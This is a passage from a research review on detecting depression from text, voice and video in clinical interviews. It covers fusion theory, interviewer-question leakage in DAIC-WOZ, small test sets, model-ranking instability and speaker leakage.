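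The rule is hard to apply to large neural networks because its result depends on how complexity is defined. Huang and colleagues point out that under one measure, adding modalities to a very large network hardly changes its complexity or even reduces it. Under that measure, following the rule would always mean adding more modalities.

Their experiment used acted conversations with six emotion labels. With all 13,200 training examples, a model using text, audio and video was 53.9% accurate, compared with 49.9% for text alone. With about 132 examples, the scores were 46.4% and 45.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper's discussion describes three-way fusion as worse than a single modality when examples are scarce, but in its table, fusion is more accurate than text at every sample size. At about 13 and 132 examples, three modalities were less accurate than two.

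#### Newer bounds

*Quantifying Multimodal Capabilities* (Zhou, Zhang and Liu, 2026) extends the 2021 theorem to models that learn how similar two examples are. With 107 examples and δ = 0.05, the corresponding sample-size terms add up to 0.57C, which is smaller but still more than half of the largest possible loss. Another theorem in the paper is meant to show a minimum benefit from adding modalities, but it concerns fit to the training data, where a more flexible model has an advantage anyway. Its printed inequality also has the opposite sign from the paper's explanation.

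Mohsin and Abdulrashid argue that complementary modalities reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. Their proof shows only that a combined model's capacity is at most the sum of the two separate capacities. If a scan model has a capacity of 10 and a records model has 5, the combined model can have up to 15, more than either alone. So the proof doesn't rule out that fusion needs more data.

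They also tested fusion on synthetic images and patient records, and the results ran in the opposite direction from the worked example:

| Training examples per class | Images | Records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.4% | 45.6% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 45.6% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 88.3% | 45.6% | 89.4% |
| 40 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% |

Fusion helped most with the fewest examples. One likely reason is that the added records contained only three numbers, while the images had 1,024 pixels. A model can learn from three informative numbers with few examples, so adding them is very different from adding 88 weak voice features. The formula does not explain why fusion fell behind at 40 examples, so the cause is more likely to be training or chance. The records model scored the same at the three smallest sizes, which suggests that it was putting every case in the same class.

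#### When can a second modality save labels?

*A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (Lu, 2023) identifies two conditions under which training with two modalities needs fewer labelled examples. The first, "connection", is that a model can learn to predict one modality from the other. The second, "heterogeneity", is that the label is easier to learn from both modalities than from one.

Lu illustrates this with inputs x and y = θx, where θ is unknown, and a label of sin(1/y). Someone who sees x and y together can calculate θ from a single example by dividing y by x. Learning the label directly from x is much harder, since many values of θ can fit the same training examples. In the best cases, Lu's bound on the error is smaller than the bound for learning from one modality by a factor proportional to √n.

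The method learns the connection from many unlabelled pairs and the predictor from a smaller labelled set. At test time it receives only one modality and estimates the other. In clinical interviews, speech recognition would be a natural connection, because developers can train a recogniser on ordinary speech without any diagnoses, and depression is often easier to predict from words than from sound. Lu's result is therefore a much stronger reason to transcribe a recording than to add the voice to a transcript, since people can say the same words in many different voices and no model could recover the voice from the words.

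### Joint training can fail with plenty of data

The guarantees above assume that training finds the best model. In practice it may not, and then more data doesn't necessarily help.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action from about 240,000 videos. The inputs were video frames, sound and optical flow, which records movement between frames. They gave each multimodal network a separate encoder for each of its inputs and trained the encoders together.

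| Inputs | Multimodal accuracy | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Frames and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (frames) |

The multimodal networks usually did better on the training videos but always did worse on new ones, so they were overfitting. Overfitting was greatest with sound and least with frames. A single training schedule therefore suits neither, because by the time the network has learned enough from the frames, it has already started to memorise the sound.

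Wang and colleagues measure this with an overfitting-to-generalisation ratio. They divide the growth in the gap between training and validation loss by the improvement in validation loss over the same period of training. Suppose text improves validation loss by 0.2 while the gap grows by 0.1, and voice improves it by 0.1 while the gap grows by 0.3. The ratio is 0.5 for text and 3 for voice, so most of what the network learns from voice does not carry over to new people.

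Their solution, gradient blending, gives each modality its own classifier in addition to the joint one and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. Each weight is proportional to the improvement divided by the square of the growth in the gap. In this example, text would get 18 times as much weight as voice. On the action videos, blending raised the accuracy of frames and sound to 74.7% with fixed weights and 75.8% with weights updated during training. The sound therefore contained useful information that ordinary joint training had failed to use.

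#### Modalities that compete

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical explanation for this kind of failure. In their data model, every class has its own feature in each of two modalities. The feature is clear in most examples but too weak to identify the class in a small share of them, μ₁ for one modality and μ₂ for the other. The network has a one-layer encoder for each modality and adds the encoders' outputs.

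A network that trains on one modality learns all its features and fails only on the unclear cases, so its test error is about μ₁ or μ₂. A jointly trained network also fits the training data perfectly, but for each class it learns the feature from only one modality. Its test error is approximately

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins, and they add up to about 1. This is a weighted average of the two separate errors, so it cannot be lower than the better one. If text were unclear in 10% of cases, voice in 30%, and text won 80% of the time, the joint error would be 14%, compared with 10% for text alone. A network that had learned both modalities could do much better, since it would fail mainly when both were unclear. If that happened independently, it would be in 3% of cases.

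One modality dominates because small differences in the random starting weights grow quickly. Early in training, how fast a feature grows depends on a power of its current strength. If that power is 2, and two features start at strengths of 0.10 and 0.09, the stronger one reaches 10 when the other has reached only 0.83. By then the network fits most of the training data, so it learns little more from the weaker modality.

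The proof does not depend on the dataset being small. It requires a very large number of classes, but depression detection usually has two, so the formula may not apply directly to clinical models. The proof also covers only encoders that start from random weights. Pretrained encoders that are kept fixed have already learned their features and cannot lose them through competition.

#### Greedy learning

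*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a jointly trained network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest. Once the network can fit the training data using that modality, little training error remains to drive learning from the others.

They test this with a conditional utilisation rate. For two modalities, a and b, they compare the network's accuracy with both and its accuracy after blocking the information from b:

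$$u(b\mid a) = \frac{\text{accuracy with both} - \text{accuracy without } b}{\text{accuracy with both}}$$

Blocking a modality means replacing its contribution with its average contribution over the training set. One network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images made almost no use of the video. The rate, which is the fraction of accuracy lost when a modality is blocked, was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. If accuracy with both were 80%, blocking depth would reduce it to about 30%, and blocking colour would reduce it to about 79%.

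A low rate is not always a fault, because the ignored modality may contain no new information. Wu and colleagues therefore guided the networks to learn from the underused modality, and found that the networks generalised better on three datasets, none of them clinical. They warn that gradient blending can be unstable on small datasets, because it needs held-out examples to measure overfitting during training.

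A clinical model with a pretrained language encoder would probably learn fastest from text. Greedy learning would then make the fusion model behave like a text-only model, with similar accuracy. Greedy learning therefore more easily explains why adding voice may not help than why it would make the results worse.

### Which problem do the clinical studies have?

Hassan and colleagues' results on E-DAIC fit both explanations. The network they trained from scratch, which did far worse than text alone, had many weights to estimate from few participants and trained its modalities jointly. Late fusion, which did better than text alone, avoided both problems because each model was trained separately and the final step combined only three yes-or-no predictions.

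SIGMA's predictions barely depended on the voice, which resembles greedy learning. But Tang and colleagues favored text by training it first, and their voice features were weak, so greedy learning may not be the cause.

Extra inputs do not always hurt predictions on a small dataset. In Weber and colleagues' study, fusion improved performance. They trained the models separately, and the text model was weak, which left plenty of room for improvement.

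Two experiments would help distinguish the causes. Researchers could train the same text and fusion models on 50, 100 and 150 participants and see whether fusion catches up with the text model, as it should if estimation errors are the main problem. They could also keep the number of participants and model size fixed, and compare joint training with training each encoder separately. If separate training removed the drop in performance, the voice features would not be the cause.

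## What do the text models pick up?

Text models for depression rely heavily on what people say about their symptoms and treatment. In some interview datasets, a model can also identify many depressed participants from the interviewer's questions alone, because those questions depend on the participant's earlier answers. Text models still outperform voice models when researchers remove the questions, so the questions cannot fully explain the difference, but they do make some published text scores misleading.

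### Two reports from the same person

Participants in the DAIC interviews filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview, as Lin explains in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). Ellie then asked about some of the same symptoms, with questions such as how they had been feeling lately and what they were like when they didn't get enough sleep. A text model trained on these interviews therefore uses one self-report, the interview, to predict another, the PHQ-8.

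Some answers come close to stating the label. In an example from *HiMA-MDD* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating language models, a participant asked about recent feelings mentions depression and having "hit rock bottom", and later reports a diagnosis. The system scores low mood 3 out of 3, as the participant did on the questionnaire.

An interview doesn't have to cover all eight symptoms to reveal the total, because people who have one symptom tend to have others. Tang and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.911 for the PHQ-8 in E-DAIC. Alpha measures how closely a questionnaire's items rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. If all eight items varied equally and were equally correlated, this alpha would imply a correlation of about r = 0.56 between any two of them. The correlation between the sum of m items and the total would then be

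$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,(1+7r)}{8\,(1+(m-1)\,r)}}$$

This gives 0.78 for one item, 0.89 for two and 0.93 for three. A model that exactly predicted someone's answers to the items on sleep and mood could estimate the total quite well without any information about their appetite or concentration.

The interview and the questionnaire overlap a great deal, but in practice language models recover only part of the questionnaire from the interview. Lin had 11 open-weight models, the largest with 21 billion parameters, fill in the PHQ-8 for the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ, without training them on labelled interviews. Across 880 combinations of prompt, answer format and scoring rule, AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75. Averaging the scores from 330 of these combinations explained 53% of the variance in the true totals, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73.

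One of Lin's prompts told the models to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported and to treat all others as absent. This lowered the share of people they flagged as depressed by a median of 27 percentage points. The prompt had less effect on who ranked highest. When every combination of model and prompt had to flag the same number of people, changing to this prompt altered 14% of decisions, compared with 25% for changing the model. Explicit reports may therefore account for much of the ranking, although the models may have kept using other cues despite the instruction.

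*EDA* (2026), a system that collects evidence for each symptom before assessing depression, treats unmentioned symptoms as unknown instead of absent, since they may still be present. It also records statements about diagnosis and treatment separately, so "I see a therapist" does not count as a report of low mood.

Text models don't seem to do well only because the label is a self-report, since they do better when a clinician supplies the label. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) pooled 15 text models from 11 studies, leaving out studies based only on public datasets such as DAIC-WOZ. The correlation between prediction and label was 0.69 for clinicians' diagnoses and 0.50 for self-report questionnaires.

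This is some evidence that label overlap is not the whole explanation, but the two groups of studies also used different kinds of text. Seven of the eight models with clinicians' labels used transcribed speech, while all seven with self-report labels used written material such as messages, diaries and social media posts. The speech may have been more informative. Clinicians also base their diagnoses partly on what patients tell them, so using their labels reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

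### The same person on different topics

Ishikawa and Duke tested how text and audio models respond when people talk about symptoms. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, rate short stretches of each E-DAIC participant's speech from 0, for no depression-related topic or cue, to 3, for strong, direct or repeated ones. They used these ratings to build a symptom-dense and a symptom-light excerpt for each person, each with at least ten seconds of speech. They left out the stretches in between. The text and audio models then gave a probability of depression for each excerpt.

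Because both excerpts come from the same person, differences in age, accent or general health cannot explain a change in the score.

| | Average change from symptom-light to symptom-dense |
|---|---|
| Text | +0.422 |
| Audio | −0.004 |

The text result covers all 275 participants. For the 132 who had both text and audio pairs, the text score rose by 0.409 more than the audio score. The difference appeared in all five random starts, each with a p-value of 0.0002, about the lowest possible with 5,000 random permutations.

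Text scores must have risen for many people who were not depressed. Even if the probability had gone from 0 to 1 for all 86 depressed participants, the other 189 would still need an average rise of 0.16 to bring the overall average to 0.422. The text model therefore responds partly to the topic, or to symptoms too mild to reach the cut-off. The ratings cannot separate these possibilities well, because a stretch could score 2 just because it was clearly about a depression-related topic. For example, a stretch in which someone explains that they used to sleep badly might score 2.

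The audio score may have stayed flat because the model had learned very little. Such a model gives everyone a similar probability whatever they talk about. Voice models often do poorly on E-DAIC, and SIGMA's was close to useless, so the flat score does not show that it had found a sign of depression that stays constant across topics. A comparison with an audio model that predicted depression as well as the text model would be more informative.

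Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge that a different rating scheme could change the size of the effect, and no clinician checked the ratings. Their test also leaves open how well a text model could distinguish depressed people from others using only the symptom-light excerpts. If it still did well, symptom talk would raise its scores without being essential to its accuracy.

*DepressionAgent* includes a related experiment on the video blogs in D-Vlog. Deleting explicit depression-related words from the transcripts reduced the system's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.2%. Deleting the whole sentences that contained them reduced it to 86.9%, an increase of about 70% in the error rate. However, the system still received the original audio and video, which may have compensated for the missing text, and the deleted words were still audible.

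Depressed participants also speak more negatively. *DepFlow* (2026) used a language model to classify 9,234 utterances from the DAIC-WOZ training set as positive, neutral or negative. Of the depressed participants' utterances, 36.2% were negative and 30.0% positive, compared with 30.2% negative and 35.2% positive for the other participants.

*DepFlow* calls this difference a semantic shortcut, but that seems too strong, because hopelessness and feeling bad about oneself are symptoms of depression. Part of the difference could still come from the interview. If Ellie asks people with a past diagnosis more questions about it, they will spend more time on unhappy subjects.

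### When the questions give away the answer

In *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the corpus, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested how much Ellie's questions reveal. They trained some models only on what participants said and others only on what Ellie said. Ellie says about 190 words per interview and has a vocabulary of 232 words, compared with 5,858 for the participants.

They used Longformer and a graph network that links each interview to its words and learns how strongly each word indicates depression. The table gives their results for the 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The numbers in the last column were derived from the published F1 scores.

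| Model | Text used | Macro-F1 | Correct (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 30 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 30 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 31 |
| Both graph networks | Both | 0.90 | 32 |

The last row counts people as depressed only if both networks classified them as depressed. Ellie's advantage is only four people for Longformer and one for the graph network. This matters less than how well the networks do on her side, which contains none of the participants' answers.

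The useful words were mostly in the second half of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer given only the second half of her questions still scored 0.84, compared with 0.60 for one given only the first half.

One interview shows how the questions reveal the label. Ellie asks, "have you been diagnosed with depression", and the participant says yes. She then asks, "how long ago were you diagnosed", followed by "do you still go to therapy now". The participant has stopped going, so she asks why. Nobody would ask the second question after a no, so it shows that the participant answered yes to the first. If the person controlling Ellie suspected depression and asked more about it, the model could also learn from that person's judgement.

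Watawana and colleagues extended the test to E-DAIC and to ANDROIDS, the Italian corpus. The scores below are macro-F1 on the development sets, except for ANDROIDS, where they are averages from five-fold cross-validation.

| Corpus | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
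| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

On E-DAIC, the graph network mostly used questions about coping and therapy, such as "Do you feel therapy is useful?" The interviewer's text worked best on ANDROIDS, where a score of 0.98 means only two or three mistakes in 116 people. This is surprising because the ANDROIDS interviewers had instructions to say very little. The network relied there on words from ordinary questions about family, work and the past week.

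Those questions do not follow up on a reported symptom, so something else must distinguish the groups. The interviewers may have worded their questions differently for patients and healthy participants.

Transcription errors could also contribute. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, Watawana and colleagues treated the gaps between the participant's turns as the interviewer's speech and transcribed them automatically. In one published E-DAIC excerpt, the text attributed to the interviewer, Ellie, includes "Thanks for watching!", which is probably a transcription error. Speech recognisers sometimes produce phrases like this from silence or noise, so the interviewer's text may contain traces of pauses or recording conditions. Watawana and colleagues did not test either explanation.

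#### Less consistent results on the test sets

Models using the interviewer's text did not always score higher on the official test sets. On DAIC-WOZ, the graph network scored 0.62 with the interviewer's text and 0.59 with the participant's, but Longformer scored 0.53 with the interviewer's and 0.68 with the participant's. On E-DAIC, Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's text and 0.40 with the participant's. Labeling everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.4 on either test set, so on E-DAIC the model using the participant's text had learned almost nothing useful, and the one using the interviewer's text was still weak.

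With both kinds of text, models also scored far higher on the development sets, which the researchers used to choose model settings. The graph network's score on DAIC-WOZ fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with the interviewer's text, and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participant's. Even on the same 35 development interviews, Longformer scored 0.84 with the interviewer's text in the 2024 study and 0.73 in the 2026 one. The interviewer's questions do help predict the label, but probably less than the highest scores suggest.

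Language models that have not trained on the interviews predict depression less accurately from the questions. When Lin gave them only Ellie's side of DAIC-WOZ, the median AUROC was 0.59. A model apparently needs labelled interviews to learn which questions predict depression in this corpus. This supports Ishikawa and Duke's argument that their prompted model, which received the whole dialogue, could not have learned a shortcut from the questions because it never trained on the labels. Their model was much larger than any of Lin's, though, and may have been better at working out what a follow-up question implied.

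#### What remains after removing the questions

Text still led by a wide margin in SIGMA, which left out the interviewer's turns. The participant's answers can reveal the same history as the interviewer's questions, as when a participant tells Ellie that they have not had therapy since they were a teenager. But the participant-only graph networks drew on words from throughout the interview, unlike the interviewer-only ones, which depended on one short section.

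The script may also affect the timing of the conversation. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) combined predictions from voice, text and the timing of turns on DAIC-WOZ. The weights that worked best on the development set were 0.7 for timing, 0.3 for text and 0 for voice. A series of short follow-up questions would change the timing, so a model that uses only timing could still pick up some of Ellie's script. The development set is small, so the weights could easily differ in another sample.

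### Do structured interviews make depression easier to detect?

If text models depend on symptom talk, they should do better when the interviewer asks about symptoms. In their meta-analysis, Fisher and colleagues compared accuracy across sources of text. They used one result per dataset, so the many papers on DAIC did not dominate the average.

| Source of text | Studies | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
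|---|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical interviews | 18 | 0.84 | 0.81–0.88 |
| Text messages and chats | 5 | 0.79 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Open-ended questions | 18 | 0.75 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Conversations with therapists | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50–0.84 |

They then used meta-regression to test whether differences between the studies explained the variation in accuracy. The source of the text was the only significant factor (p = 0.032), and it explained 13.6% of the variation. Language, type of features, classifier, sample size, class balance and risk of bias were not significant. Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood produce clearer signs of depression in people's language.

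The result fits that explanation, but the evidence is modest. With seven separate tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 30% even if none of the factors mattered. Structured interviews may also produce longer answers, and the studies differ in how they recruited depressed and healthy people. These differences could raise accuracy even if the questions themselves had no effect.

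Studies in the review show that a direct question is not always enough for an accurate model. In Gao's 2024 study, Chinese participants answered questions about recent events, sleep, mood and suicidal thoughts, and the model was 94% accurate. In Cook's 2016 study, Spanish speakers answered a question about how they felt that day, and the model was only 53% accurate. The studies also used different labels and models, so the questions may not explain the gap.

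### Is symptom talk a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the condition. Talking about symptoms is therefore not a shortcut, because low mood and poor sleep are part of what doctors mean by depression, and doctors ask about them. Ishikawa and Duke also regard direct discussion of symptoms as clinically meaningful. But a model that uses it may not have found subtler signs of depression in how people use language.

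The case against using the interviewer's questions is stronger. "How long ago were you diagnosed?" predicts depression only because somebody has already asked about a diagnosis and received an answer. A model that relies on this question would probably do worse with an interviewer who follows a different script.

Talk about symptoms also may not distinguish depression from other kinds of distress. In Lin's study, the language models' scores correlated with PTSD symptoms about as strongly as with depression. The depression and PTSD questionnaires had a correlation of 0.84 in this sample, so even a perfect depression score would have correlated strongly with PTSD. But among people below the depression cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms were more likely to test positive than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. Talkative people were also more likely to test positive than quieter people with the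 same PHQ-8 score.

A model that mainly detects reported symptoms may add little to a questionnaire. If people are willing to describe their symptoms, eight written questions can collect much of the same information without a sixteen-minute interview. Lin tested a related use, estimating what share of a group is depressed. Forty completed questionnaires alone gave almost as precise an estimate as the same questionnaires combined with the language models' ratings, with 95% intervals 25 to 27 percentage points wide across the two methods.

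Text models could be more useful when the conversation is happening anyway. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) tested them on transcripts of routine primary care visits. The models identified 68% to 74% of the patients with depression, and 40% to 45% of the patients they flagged had it. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which doctors identified about 50% of cases in routine practice, and 42% of their positive diagnoses were correct. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different patients, but it suggests that text models can help without a scripted depression interview. However, the paper suggests that its better-performing approach worked partly by picking up short passages in which patients disclosed symptoms.

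People who hide their symptoms are a harder problem, and one that is difficult to see in PHQ-8 labels because they rely on self-report. Suppose a depressed person denies having symptoms on the questionnaire and again in the interview. The dataset labels them "not depressed", so a text model that predicts this from their answers is scored as correct, while a voice model that detects the depression is scored as giving a false positive. These datasets can therefore favour text for people whose voice or face might reveal something they do not say. A fairer comparison needs labels from clinicians who have evidence beyond the person's own account, and recordings in which people talk about something other than their symptoms.

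## Are the datasets large enough to show which modality is better?

Most of these datasets are too small to show whether text or fusion is better by a few percentage points. They can show only large differences, such as text's lead over voice in SIGMA. Some studies also test voice models on people whose voices were in the training data, which can make voice seem better than text. Small studies often report high scores that drop when the models are tested on new people or new datasets.

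### What 56 people can show

Suppose a model is right about 42 of the 56 people in the E-DAIC test set, or 75%. The standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{56}} = 0.058$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, in each direction, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%. Recall is even less certain because it depends only on the depressed participants. With 21 of them, a recall of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

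Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than comparing them on different people, because both models face the same easy and hard cases. McNemar's test uses this pairing by counting only the people for whom one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right for about half of these people.

Suppose a text model and a fusion model disagree on 20% of people, and the text model is 5 points more accurate. Then only the text model is correct for about 12.5% of people, and only the fusion model for about 7.5%. Among 56 people, that is roughly seven people versus four. If the two models were equally accurate, eleven disagreements would still split at least that unevenly 55% of the time.

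The number of people needed to detect a difference in accuracy of d, when the models disagree on a share q of people, is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Difference in accuracy | Models disagree on 10% | On 20% | On 30% |
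|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,742 | 2,614 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |

Detecting a 5-point difference when two models disagree on 20% of people takes 626 people, about eleven times the 56 in the E-DAIC test set. With 56 people, the difference would have to be about 16 points to be detectable. Testing on all 275 people in E-DAIC, as Ishikawa and Duke did using leave-one-out, would reduce this to about 7.5 points.

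A lead of fewer than six people cannot be significant at the 5% level, however large the test set is, even if one model is right in every disagreement. In the exact version of the test, being right in all of five disagreements gives a p-value of 0.063, and being right in all of six gives 0.031. The gains from fusion for depression in Hassan and colleagues (one to three people) and from speech features in LAPE (three and five people) are therefore too small to reach that level.

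Weber and colleagues' fusion gain might be statistically significant. Their fusion model was right about 38 of 47 people and their text model about 30. A lead of eight is significant if the two models disagreed on no more than twelve people, but the published precision and recall are not enough to work out that number.

Finding no significant difference between text and fusion is not evidence that they are equally good. If fusion were truly 10 points better and the models disagreed on 20% of people, a test on 56 people would miss the difference about six times out of ten. More papers on the same test set do not solve this, because any peculiarity of those 56 people affects the results of every paper.

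### Training data adds more variation

These calculations treat each model as fixed, but a model trained on a different hundred people would also score differently. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured the combined effect in brain imaging and in simulations. With 100 people, cross-validated accuracy was often wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction, compared with 7 from the test sample alone. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty from the spread of scores across folds, which underestimates it because the folds share training data.

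Varoquaux also examined a contest to detect schizophrenia from the brain scans of 144 people. The organisers scored each entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people. An entry's two scores could differ by about 15 points.

In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) studied how sample size affects text and voice models. Their company, Ellipsis Health, had about 65,000 recorded answers to questions on topics such as home life, each labelled with the speaker's PHQ-8 result. They drew training sets of 200 to 51,000 answers and test sets of 200 to 7,000, and ran 25 experiments for each combination of sizes.

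Scores varied too much with fewer than about 1,000 test answers. With 20,000 training answers, the text model needed 1,000 test answers to keep its AUROC within 2.5% of its average, and the voice model needed 5,000. With 200 or 500 training answers, even 7,000 test answers were not enough for either model.

Text was better overall. It passed an AUROC of 0.60 with 500 training answers, while voice needed 2,000. Rutowski and colleagues still conclude that voice coped better with the smallest training sets. They probably mean that its scores were steadier, since they were no higher than text's.

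These sizes do not apply directly to E-DAIC, because each answer lasted only about 80 seconds, far less than an interview, and most speakers gave several. Both models were also fine-tuned networks, which need more labels than a prompted language model.

### Ranking 96 models on E-DAIC

Ishikawa and Duke tested whether the official E-DAIC split can rank models reliably. They used every combination of text, voice and face, plus one that added a language model's depression score to all three. They paired each of these eight input sets with two ways of pooling the features and six classifiers, which made 96 models. They ranked the models by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set, then ranked them again on the 56 test participants.

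The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set. The best model on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation, and no model was in the top three of both. About a quarter of all pairs of models changed order between the two rankings. That figure includes pairs with very different scores, so models only a few points apart probably changed order more often.

They also estimated how much the winning model's rank depended on which people were in the test set. They drew 56 people from the set at random, with replacement, 4,000 times and ranked the models again each time. The winner stayed first in only 32% of the draws, and the 95% range for its rank was 1st to 19th.

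Choosing the best of many models also inflates its score. If 96 models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent mistakes, we would expect the best to score about 88% on 56 people. Real models share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it grows with the number of models a researcher tries. Hassan and colleagues tried fourteen fusion set-ups on the test set, so fusion had many chances to score well by luck, although they also chose their text model by its test score.

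The test set is still useful. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70, so a model that did very well in one rarely did very badly in the other. Some of the changes in rank may also come from real differences between the interviews, since the test set includes only automatic ones. But a three-point gap between text and fusion on this test set could easily reverse with a different 56 people.

Ishikawa and Duke do not break the rankings down by modality, so their experiment does not show how often text-only and fusion models swapped ranks.

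### Recognising the speaker instead of depression

Subject leakage usually happens when researchers cut interviews into clips and then split the clips at random between the training and test sets. Every clip has its speaker's label, so a model that recognises a voice from the training data can repeat that person's label without detecting any sign of depression.

Voice and video models are likely to benefit most, because voices and faces identify people well. A short transcript excerpt gives weaker clues to identity, such as a favourite phrase or the name of a home town.

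Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test data in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, using voice clips from DAIC-WOZ. Their test set was 714 clips, half of the clips from each of 38 people. One version of the training data contained 5,117 clips from the other 151 people. The other version replaced 714 of those clips with the unused clips from the 38 test speakers. The test clips and the amount of training data were therefore the same in both cases.

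| Voice model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, speakers also in training |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec, not fine-tuned | 54.1% | 76.8% |
| wav2vec, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% |
| wav2vec, fine-tuned, using all layers | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| XLS-R and eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 67.0% |

Another variant was 54.8% accurate, apparently because it put every clip in the same class. The fine-tuned wav2vec model was only about four points more accurate than that on new speakers, although it scored nearly 98% on familiar ones.

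Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the models could identify the 38 speakers. The fine-tuned wav2vec model named the right person for 91% of clips, compared with 2.6% for guessing. They then trained a version to make speakers harder to identify. Identification fell to 67%, but accuracy for depression stayed at 94.8%, so the model may still have had enough information about identity to predict depression from it. Keeping each person's clips on one side of the split is safer than trying to remove identity afterwards.

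Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, trained models to predict PHQ-8 totals from DAIC-WOZ utterances of 10 to 30 seconds, using voice, text or both. They split the data by participant in one set of experiments and by utterance in the other, so in the second set the same people could appear in both training and validation. The table gives the mean absolute error in questionnaire points, averaged over 25 runs.

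| Input | Participants kept apart | With leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Text | 4.76 | 4.51 |
| Voice and text | 4.90 | 4.06 |

When the same participants appeared in both the training and test sets, this leakage reversed the ranking and moved text from the lowest error to the highest. The small improvement for text without leakage was not statistically significant.

Leakage raised the voice model's error from 5.00 to 5.37 on people who appeared in neither training nor validation, probably because more of the model's training had gone into recognising individuals.

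This is good evidence that leakage favours voice, but weak evidence that text is better when there is no leakage. When no participant was in both the training and validation data, none of the models did better in validation than predicting the average score for everyone, and the differences between them were small. Neither study tested video.

Leakage is fairly common. Danylenko and Unold found it in at least 6 of 66 DAIC-WOZ papers and could not rule it out in another 16. *The Illusion of Detection* (Sha, Qualter and colleagues) identified leakage or a high risk of it in 12 of 25 studies of depression and voice, although in two cases the main sign was that the training and validation curves looked suspiciously alike. A review, *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026), excluded 32 evaluations for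 splitting clips without separating speakers.

Since leakage mostly helps voice, it cannot explain why text so often performs better. It could explain some published results in which voice or fusion did better, but not Weber and colleagues' result, because they used the official split, which puts no participant in both the training and test sets. The literature also has a bias in favour of text. At least 28 of the 66 papers in Danylenko and Unold's review included the interviewer's speech, which can reveal the label.

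### Why small studies report high scores

Scores can be too high even without leakage. Only 20 of those 66 papers reported results on a separate test set, and most of the others reported only validation scores. Fifty-four of the 66 relied on a single run.

Weber and colleagues mention an earlier DAIC-WOZ system, by Dai and colleagues, that combined audio, video and the meaning of the words. Its F1 score of 0.96 on the development set would have been misleading on its own, because it made fusion look nearly perfect, while the score on the test set was 0.67. If these F1 scores are for the depressed class, the system made one mistake in 35 people on the development set and between 7 and 14 mistakes in 47 people on the test set.

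More training data should normally make a model more accurate, but published results often show the opposite. Varoquaux found that brain imaging studies with fewer people tended to report higher accuracy. *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2022) examined the relationship between sample size and accuracy in 77 papers on detecting dementia from speech. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the two across 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease.

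Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, offer a mathematical explanation. They model the accuracy that a research team observes with n people as

$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n$$

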